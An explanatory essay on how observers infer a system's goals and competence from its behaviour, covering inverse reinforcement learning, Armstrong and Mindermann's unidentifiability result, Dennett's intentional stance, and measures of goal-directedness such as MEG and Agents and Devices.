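To avoid assuming the wrong goal, an observer could first find out the system's actual goal and then judge it by that. Economists do something similar when they treat people's purchases as evidence of their preferences. Computer scientists call the task of inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) he and Andrew Ng gave three algorithms for it. They hoped such methods would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists work out what a natural system is maximising.

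Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible for some reward, but many rewards can still fit the same behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to a driver, she does equally well by going home or circling the block. Ng and Russell's solution was to choose a reward that fits the behaviour, makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and is zero in most states. The chosen reward is not guaranteed to be the system's own.

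Someone judging a system's intelligence also can't assume that it always chooses the best action for its goal, so they have to work out the goal and the competence together.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a woman drinks tea on 88% of mornings and coffee on the rest. A common way to allow for mistakes is to assume that the chance of each option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β (beta) stands for competence. This is the rule from the maze studies, with β equal to 1/τ. For two options it becomes

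chance of tea = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the reward from tea minus the reward from coffee. Someone with a high β nearly always takes the drink she values more, someone with a β of 0 picks at random, and someone with a negative β usually takes the drink she values less. The chance of tea is 88% whenever β × gap equals 2.

| β | Gap | What she is like | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
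| 2 | 1 | Chooses well and likes tea a little more | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | Chooses less carefully but cares more about tea | 0.88 |
| −2 | −1 | Likes coffee more and reliably picks tea | 0.12 |

Her score is how often she chooses the drink she values more. Watching her for another ten years would only make the observer more certain of the 88% figure.

Offering her more drinks reveals a little more about her preferences. If she picks coffee over water 73% of the time, β × gap is 1 for that pair, so under all three explanations the gap between tea and coffee is twice the gap between coffee and water. But her choices still don't show whether β is positive, which would mean she likes tea best and water least, or negative, which would reverse that order.

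### Any reward fits any behaviour

The problem extends beyond this formula, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching can add nothing.

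Even this observer can't rule out any reward. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the person's actual behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three extreme pairs that fit whatever the person does:

- **Perfectly rational.** The reward is 1 for doing exactly what the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
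- **Indifferent.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.
- **Perfectly anti-rational.** The reward is −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else. The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An observer can't tell from a woman's choices alone whether she wants what she drinks each morning, wants nothing, or chooses each drink because she dislikes it. Someone who assumes she wants what she drinks would call her choices perfect, while someone who assumes she dislikes it would call them the worst possible. If she wants nothing, there is no standard to judge them by.

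Although these explanations look contrived, Occam's razor does not exclude them if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann used this measure, as Legg and Hutter did. Any planner and reward that fit the person can be run together to produce her policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three extreme pairs needs only that program and a few extra instructions. If the policy takes a million bits to describe and the instructions take a hundred, the extreme pairs are within a hundred bits or so of the shortest explanation.

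Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer. It would have to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and people can change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that each reasonable account contains many arbitrary choices, and so a lot of information that is not in the behaviour.

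This part of their argument is unproven and open to doubt. If a brain stores wants in one place and plans how to satisfy them in another, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might have the same structure. The reasonable explanation would then be about as short as the extreme ones, but the observer would still have no way to choose among them.

The reversed explanation is harder to rule out. If a planner and a reward fit someone's behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward, because the two minus signs cancel. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right, even if the minus signs make the reversed version a few bits longer. Engineers often write a goal as a penalty for the program to minimise. Such a program can be identical, line for line, to one that minimises a reward, so its length can't show whether the number it minimises stands for something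 good or bad.

As with universal intelligence, the result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the reasonable explanation could be a single symbol in a sufficiently unusual language, but whoever designed that language would need to know which explanation was reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy.

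The direction of the goal matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a friend is buying the woman a drink and knows that she values one of the two drinks one unit more than the other, but not which. Choosing either drink might lose the whole unit. Tossing a coin loses half a unit on average whichever she prefers, and no other plan can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward for which it loses at least half of the most that any helper could lose.

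### When beliefs are unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the person's surroundings and is unsure only what she wants and how competently she pursues it. If the observer is also unsure what she believes, even more explanations fit her behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) asked in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a system. The intentional stance is Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

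The observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs, and imagines an environment for it in which an event called success may or may not happen. This environment represents both the system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings. If no other behaviour would give a higher chance of at least one success there, the observer can consistently treat the system as a perfectly rational agent with that goal and those beliefs.

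Every system behaves as well as possible for at least one imagined environment. If success is impossible there, for example, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test, which requires a system to behave in the only way that is best for some environment, does not pick out the real agents either. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that pass are all the deterministic ones, meaning those that always respond in the same way to the same history. Their proof uses an imagined environment where doing anything other than what the system does makes success impossible forever. Similarly, a driver who believes that every turning off her route leads to a collapsed bridge is doing the best she can to get home by circling the block.

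Random behaviour fails the test because it is a mixture of other policies. If a driver tosses a coin to choose between left and right, her chance of success is the average of her chances if she always went left and if she always went right. At least one of those two policies must do as well as the average, so tossing a coin is never the only best policy.

Random behaviour can be the only best policy available to a system that forgets. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions, and at each one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. If she always turns, she leaves too early, and if she never turns, she misses the exit. Turning with a probability of one half gets her there a quarter of the time, which is the best she can do without a memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle, known as the absent-minded driver, to show this.

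McGregor and colleagues show that, for a system without such limits, bizarre readings can remain consistent as the system goes on acting. If a reading fits at one moment, the observer can update the attributed beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule, and the updated reading will fit at the next moment.

These theorems establish which readings are consistent, but not which are good. McGregor and colleagues say their framework can't yet rank the readings, and they doubt it would often be useful to explain a real agent by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. An observer can compare readings by how well they predict new behaviour. However, the theorems show that a system is not special just because it is the best possible for some combination of goals and beliefs.

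### Changing the surroundings

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's later post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour.

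The most obvious way to learn more about a system's goal is to watch it in different circumstances. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to square x of a maze. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and choose routes to x that pass through y. An experimenter can move the walls to find out whether y attracts the agent at all. In one maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent goes to y there, the experimenter also learns something about how the two rewards compare.

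Amin and Singh then imagine an experimenter who can connect the squares in any way. She offers the agent a choice between pairs of squares and keeps the winners until she finds the one it values most. She uses the same method to find the one it values least. For every other square, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares, and adjusts the odds until the agent is about to switch from one option to the other. Each experiment can test many squares at once. With 100 squares, she needs about seven experiments to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven more to estimate the value of each remaining square to within 1% of the range between the best and the worst.

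Some uncertainty about the agent's rewards remains, but most of it is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in scale, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. An agent with a reward of zero everywhere might also happen to behave as if it wanted x, and no experiment can rule that out.

In a more realistic test, the experimenter could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When Amin and Singh used a single maze, even the best of the many settings they tried gave an estimate that was wrong by more than 5 on average for at least one square. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible was effective. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity also remains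 if a person and a machine act together to clear it up but have only one task.

Varying the surroundings works for Amin and Singh because they assume the agent acts optimally in every maze. A perfectly anti-rational agent would always choose the square it values less, so the experimenter would infer its values in reverse, taking its worst square for its best. She could not detect the mistake, because every later choice would fit the reversed values.

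Knowing one of the woman's preferences can be enough to tell whether she prefers tea or coffee. Suppose a café raises the price of tea. If she prefers tea and wants to keep her money, she will buy less of it. If she prefers coffee, wants to keep her money and reliably picks what she values less, she will buy more tea, because the higher price makes it an even worse option. The price at which she buys each drink half the time also shows how much the difference between them is worth to her in pounds, which distinguishes a careful chooser from a less careful one with a stronger preference. But the observer has to assume that she wants money and is as competent with money as with drinks. If she wanted to get rid of her money, she would also buy less tea if she preferred coffee and reliably picked what she valued less.

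Changing a person's surroundings can also change their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An experimenter who combines evidence from several situations must assume that the goal stayed the same throughout.

### Assuming particular mistakes

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning since 2008 has assumed that people choose with the exponential rule and a positive β. This rules out the reversed explanation by assumption. It also treats mistakes as random, so an observer who relies on it and sees someone make the same mistake every day will conclude that the person wants the result.

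For example, suppose that a woman sets her alarm so that she can go for a run, but turns it off and stays in bed on 19 mornings out of 20. If her mistakes are random, she evidently prefers to stay in bed. But people also give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. Suppose that staying in bed is worth 6 to her at once, a run is worth 10 a day later, and she divides each value by 1 plus the number of days she has to wait for it. In the morning, staying in bed is worth 6 and the run is worth 10/2, or 5, so she turns off the alarm. A day earlier, the same rewards were worth 6/2, or 3, and 10/3, or about 3.3, so she set the alarm.

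Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models of this kind, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. The models infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, including short-sighted planning and this way of discounting the future. Such models can recover a goal that a person repeatedly fails to reach, but the observer has to decide in advance which mistakes the model will allow for. If the woman sets her alarm only to please her husband, a model that doesn't include this possibility will wrongly infer that she wants to run and keeps failing to.

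When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reposted Armstrong's article *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, he raised the idea of having a computer learn the biases and the reward at the same time. He summed up Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann do see promise in methods that begin with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the data. These methods assume that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational. Most observers would accept that assumption, but in making it they partly decide how competent people are before looking at what they do.

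### Regret and learning

A person's reactions to her own choices may show which were mistakes. If the tea drinker always sighs after drinking coffee, she probably prefers tea. Someone who preferred coffee but reliably chose the wrong drink would regret the tea. Regret can therefore distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices.

The observer has to assume that the regret is genuine. Armstrong points out that people sometimes lie or mislead. A guest may say she is sorry to miss a party she was dreading, for example. In the reversed explanation, the contrary planner might produce the sighs too. An earlier post in the series, *Normative assumptions*, suggests looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. But to identify those signs, researchers need some cases where they already know the regret is genuine.

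How behaviour changes with learning can also suggest the goal. If a mouse turns left half the time in its first week and 95% of the time a month later, its early right turns look like mistakes. Calling them mistakes assumes that practice brings behaviour closer to what the animal wants. But a habit can grow against a person's wishes, as when a woman smokes more and regrets it more every year. Observers will disagree about whether she wants to smoke if some judge by the change in her behaviour and others by her regret.

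### Looking inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand. Only one pair of hidden cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls, so they will show their cards and the winner will take the money. She may want to win, and think she probably will, given the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum, and think he will because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible under either one, so an observer who doesn't know what Alice believes about Bob's hand can't tell which goal she has.

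If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The code would reveal her goal as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. But programmers can give a variable any name, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

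Sometimes even an agent's full program does not reveal its goal. In *Humans have no values*, Armstrong imagines an agent that only presses buttons. It presses the first button until an outsider presses a switch, then a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch interferes, or it may want to press whichever button the outsider selects. Armstrong counts three natural rewards for it, and nothing in the program singles out one of them as the agent's goal.

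It would help the observer to know that an engineer had built the agent to obey whoever holds the switch. Knowing a system's origins can rule out many strange goals, including most of the extreme ones, because hardly anyone would build a system to pursue them. The observer then has to assume that the system pursues what its maker intended. For people, the nearest equivalent is to assume that apparent biases were good solutions to the problems their ancestors faced, given how little time and brainpower they had. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. People who use contraception, for example, are not failing at a goal of having as many children as possible.

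## When attributing a goal is justified, and whether it is a matter of fact

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal can fit whatever a system has done, but most of these goals are useless for predicting what it will do next. Suppose a driver has circled the block five times. One observer assumes she wants to make exactly the turns she has made so far, and another assumes she is waiting for a friend. Both goals fit all five laps, but only the second gives an observer reason to expect her to stop when somebody comes out of a building and waves. So perhaps an observer is justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so improves their predictions.

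### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what they know about the thing's physical make-up. One who takes the design stance assumes that the thing works as its maker intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. One who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace its electric currents and may know nothing about its program, but if only one move saves the computer's queen, they expect it to play that move.

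Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Critics objected that this makes minds a fiction. If "she wants tea" is only a handy way to predict her movements, perhaps she doesn't really want anything. In that case, a scientist who knew enough physics could stop talking about wants.

In his essay "True Believers", Dennett imagined Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the movements of particles. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martians would need an enormous calculation to predict this, and the human's shortcut would look like magic to them. Dennett argued that they would be missing something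 real, because they would not see that much the same thing would happen if the husband took another road or went to a different shop.

He explained what that was in "Real Patterns" (1991), using pictures made of black and white dots. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, except that nine random dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule for the blocks and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes far fewer. For Dennett, the pattern is real because a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has noticed it. If every dot is black or white at random, there is almost certainly no shorter description, and so no pattern. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way, because they allow a much shorter description of what people do, with some errors.

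On this view, whether a goal helps to describe a system is an objective question, but it can have more than one good answer. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each with its own errors, and that no deeper fact might settle which pattern showed the person's real beliefs.

### Whether a goal is worth its cost

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way his friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if they had started from a different house and taken completely different turns. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

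A commenter replied that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Others pointed out that an observer can predict this from how the ball moves at each point, without thinking about where it will finish, and that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. But the friend will drive away from the airport for a while if that is the quickest way to the motorway.

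In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether attributing a goal to a system is justified. If you send someone a record of everything the system does, adding the system's goal and how well it achieves it makes the message longer. But the recipient can then predict much of what the system does, so the record itself can be shorter. Unless the whole message becomes shorter, attributing that goal doesn't help predict what the system does.

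For example, take the woman who drinks tea on 88% of mornings. Recording each choice takes 1 bit if the recipient assumes that she tosses a coin. If the recipient knows that she prefers tea and how reliably she picks what she prefers, an efficient code uses about 0.18 bits for each tea and 3.06 for each coffee. The average is

0.88 × 0.18 + 0.12 × 3.06 ≈ 0.53 bits,

so the right goal saves about 0.47 bits per choice. If it takes 20 bits to state her goal and how reliable she is, the message becomes shorter after 43 mornings.

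If she preferred tea but chose it only 55% of the time, knowing her goal would save just 0.007 bits per choice, and it would take more than seven years to make up for the 20 bits. An observer therefore needs much more evidence to show that a system is pursuing a goal badly than that it is pursuing one well. Someone who calls a system stupid because it usually fails at its goal may need a separate reason to think it has that goal.

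"She drinks tea on 88% of mornings" is just as good a prediction and doesn't mention a goal. A goal becomes more useful than a habit when circumstances change. If the woman runs out of tea, she may borrow some from a neighbour, and if her usual café closes, she may walk to another. Her preference for tea helps predict both responses, while a list of habits would need a new entry for each situation.

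Another commenter objected that an observer who allows for enough possible preferences could explain any behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the supposed preferences have to predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. A supposed preference for making exactly the turns one has already made fails this test.

Yudkowsky also thought that an observer could recognise optimisation without knowing its final goal. Someone who found superconducting cables in alien machinery could see that the cables were an excellent way to carry electricity, even without knowing what the electricity was for. The observer would still be assuming a goal, but a modest one, since carrying electricity would serve many final goals.

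### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the choice between Dennett's physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A "device" explanation specifies how a system responds to its inputs. An "agent" explanation specifies a goal and assumes that the system takes one of the best actions for reaching it, except for mistakes at some rate.

The paper illustrates the difference with three examples from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the part of AlphaGo that can choose good moves without searching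 ahead. It only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much simpler description than a long list of numerical weights.

To compare the explanations, the observer first gives each possible device a weight and works out how likely it would be to behave as the system did. The weighted average is the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device. The observer then does the same for agents with different goals and rates of mistakes. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

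P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and what was in the square ahead, which allows 4^24, or about 280 trillion, different rules. Sharing the weight among so many rules penalises devices for their complexity.

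The ratios below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

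The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as it needed gave stronger evidence of having a goal than the one that went straight to a balloon. A simple reactive rule could explain the direct route, but very few rules would have led a device along the longer one. So a system can be fairly bad at reaching its goal and still clearly have one, if the goal is hard to reach by accident.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was better if an agent had to keep a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation was much better once the model allowed an agent to change goals occasionally.

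The comparison considers only the explanations the observer includes. It gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but assuming that all four moves were equally likely would have predicted its path about 20 times as well as the device explanation did. Similarly, a triangle trying to reach an empty corner could look like a device because that goal is not among the four on the list.

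The observer also has to decide how much to penalise complexity. If only program length counts, agents can never have more than a limited advantage over devices, because a device's program can include a planner that finds the best route to a goal. Penalising devices for computing time removes this limit, but Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may then look like an agent if there is no penalty for the agent's planning. They suggest balancing this by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. This adjustment is reasonable, but an observer who chose a different one could reach a different conclusion about a borderline case such as the thermostat.

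### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that compares a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. The observer chooses a utility function and, for each level of success a system could have at maximising it, finds the policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible. This keeps other assumptions out of the prediction. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, because entropy is the measure of randomness.

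For a single decision, these policies follow the exponential rule from the tea example, with β standing for competence. The observer chooses the β that best predicts what the system does, then compares its predictions with those of chance. If the system has n options,

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log2 P_β(action) − log2(1/n)],

where P_β(action) is the probability that the rule gives to the system's action. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up their contributions, and the rule takes later consequences into account.

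Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The rule predicts 80% when β is ln 2, because e^β is then 2, e^−β is 1/2, and 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice averages −0.72, compared with −1 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 88% of the time scores 0.47, the same as the tea drinker.

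A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable as one that always finds the cheese. But it reaches the cheese only half the time, so predicting its turns by assuming it wants cheese is no better than tossing a coin, and its MEG for that goal is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score does not depend on the units of utility, so it is the same whether cheese is worth 1 or 100. The score is zero for random behaviour and highest when the system always takes the one best action. A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

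A system that always takes the worst action also gets the maximum score. Since β can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 1 bit for the goal of getting it. For the same reason, the tea drinker scores 0.47 bits whether the observer assumes she prefers tea or coffee. Ruling out negative values of β would break the tie, but only by assuming that she is not reliably bad at getting what she wants. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. A negative score would show that the mouse avoids cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or wants it but keeps choosing the wrong direction.

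If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. They then have to decide which features of the world the goal can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for wanting to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

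The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may not be the one it was built to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for an agent in a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. They made the target easier to reach by widening it from one square to four. The agent's score for its actual goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if only those were its goal. An observer would have to change the grid, for example by blocking those squares, to find out whether the agent would go to the others.

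### Looking for goal-directedness inside a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a property that systems with different goals might share. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by choosing a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. They also compare ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero almost everywhere. They treat policies for sparse rewards as more goal-directed because collecting such rewards requires looking further ahead.

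A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into two groups, is trained to estimate the ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of both kinds and gives a policy a 90% chance of coming from a random reward, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In small artificial worlds with ten states, the best predictor was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less often and kept more future states within reach.

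Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) in worked answers to maths problems, and others on a single random token from each answer, which they treated as a sparse goal. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy using their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They tested the classifier on models trained with different maths problems. On average, its sparsity ratings were highest for models trained on one token, lower for those trained on ten tokens, and lowest for those trained on all of them.

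This shows that the type of training left a trace in the network that the classifier could recognise in new models. But it doesn't show that the trace is goal-directedness, and Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary. If the choice of token is uniformly random, training on one token rewards the same predictions on average as training on all of them. The models may have differed only in how much they learned from each example. Even a perfect version of this classifier would measure only how goal-directed a network is, and an observer judging its intelligence would still need to know the goal.

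Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the whole approach. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a classifier trained on one could fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing in its brain would stand for cheese in particular.

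They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than guessing, though a different method of reading the weights might succeed. An observer could probably identify the task by giving a network some examples and watching how it sorted them.

### Agency and reference frames

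In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first adopting a reference frame. They start from a definition that requires an agent to be separate from its surroundings, produce its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each condition.

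| What the observer has to decide | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the system ends | A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
| What causes its actions | A bird flaps its own wings, while a wrecking ball makes a wall fall, but such verdicts depend on which causes the observer includes |
| Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as wanting 20 degrees |
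| What counts as adapting | A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change |

Abel and colleagues use examples to make a good case that these choices affect the verdict. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and they suggest choosing a frame by how well it predicts or explains behaviour. If observers can compare frames this way, they have a reason to prefer some to others.

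A judgement can depend on a frame and still be objective within it. A passenger walking along a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and perhaps 105 relative to the track. Someone who says that she moves at 60 relative to the carriage is wrong. Physics has exact rules for converting measurements from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues don't yet have comparable rules for agency, so two observers with different frames may be unable to tell whether their judgements conflict.

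### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that the definition behind MEG makes any system goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.

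The formula gives the opposite result, because if every action has the same expected utility, the exponential rule gives every action the same probability whatever β is, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is then the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero means that assuming the goal does not help to predict the behaviour.

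The example does point to a different weakness in MEG, which is calculated from what an agent's actions can really achieve, not what the agent believes. A mouse that wrongly thinks an empty grid contains cheese might search it very carefully. Kryven's raters might well call the mouse intelligent, but its MEG score for seeking cheese would be zero.

Another of their examples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the result depends on how the observer models the situation. If the goal is to end up in the black hole, both directions are equally good and MEG is again zero. If the model also includes the route, the mouse may get a positive score for preferring to arrive from the left, but that is a different goal.

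The granularity problem is harder to solve. A mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not tomorrow. If the observer has seen it choose only between cheddar and nothing, "wants cheddar" and "wants cheese" have the same MEG.

An observer can separate these two goals by also offering brie. Suppose half the trials use cheddar and half use brie, and the mouse always goes towards the cheddar but ignores the brie and turns at random. "Wants cheddar" predicts the cheddar trials perfectly and gains nothing on the brie trials, for an average of 0.5 bits. "Wants any cheese equally" uses one value of β for both cheeses, and since the mouse reaches cheese in 75% of trials, it gains 0.19 bits. The finer description predicts the mouse's behaviour better, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result.

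Some finer distinctions will always be untested, such as between cheddar from two different farms. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that some goals cannot be separated in this way. If eating cheese is the only way a mouse's choices affect its hunger, the mouse will score at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. An observer who sees only those choices can't tell whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour rarely identifies one exact goal, but it can rule out many others.

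Their last example adds a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese, see what the other decides, and move at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG only works on diagrams without loops. Models from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

If the mice move at the same time, neither can react to the other's current move. The observer can remove the loop by drawing the diagram so that each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. The observer can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the surroundings and calculate a score for the first, though that score may change if the second mouse starts behaving differently. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the observer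 can learn more by watching it when it is alone. Large groups may make an exact calculation impossible in practice, but that does not mean there is nothing to measure, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out.

### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

Some of this disagreement is only about words. MacDermott and colleagues say their score depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. Rajcic and Søgaard say such a score describes how well a model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system alone. These claims are compatible. Both sides could agree that the mouse scores 0.28 bits and still disagree about whether to call this an objective measurement. Similarly, if "wants to keep the room at 20 degrees" and "is built to keep the room at 20 degrees" lead to the same predictions about a thermostat in every situation, people who argue over which is true are probably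 arguing about what "wants" means.

Other disputes concern evidence. Observers can discover whether a mouse will go towards brie, or whether an agent will settle for a more distant square when the nearest is blocked. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying AI systems in realistic simulations with many agents instead of measuring how strongly they pursue particular goals. Researchers could test which method better predicts how the systems behave after release.

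A system's internal structure can also provide evidence of how it would behave in situations nobody has tested. An ordinary thermostat has no part that responds to humidity, so an engineer who opens it can rule out the goal of keeping people comfortable in both dry and humid weather. If nothing in a mouse's nose or brain responds differently to cheddar and brie, the mouse can't reliably choose between them by type. But an observer looking for a single representation of the goal may not find one. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mouse brains tracked progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

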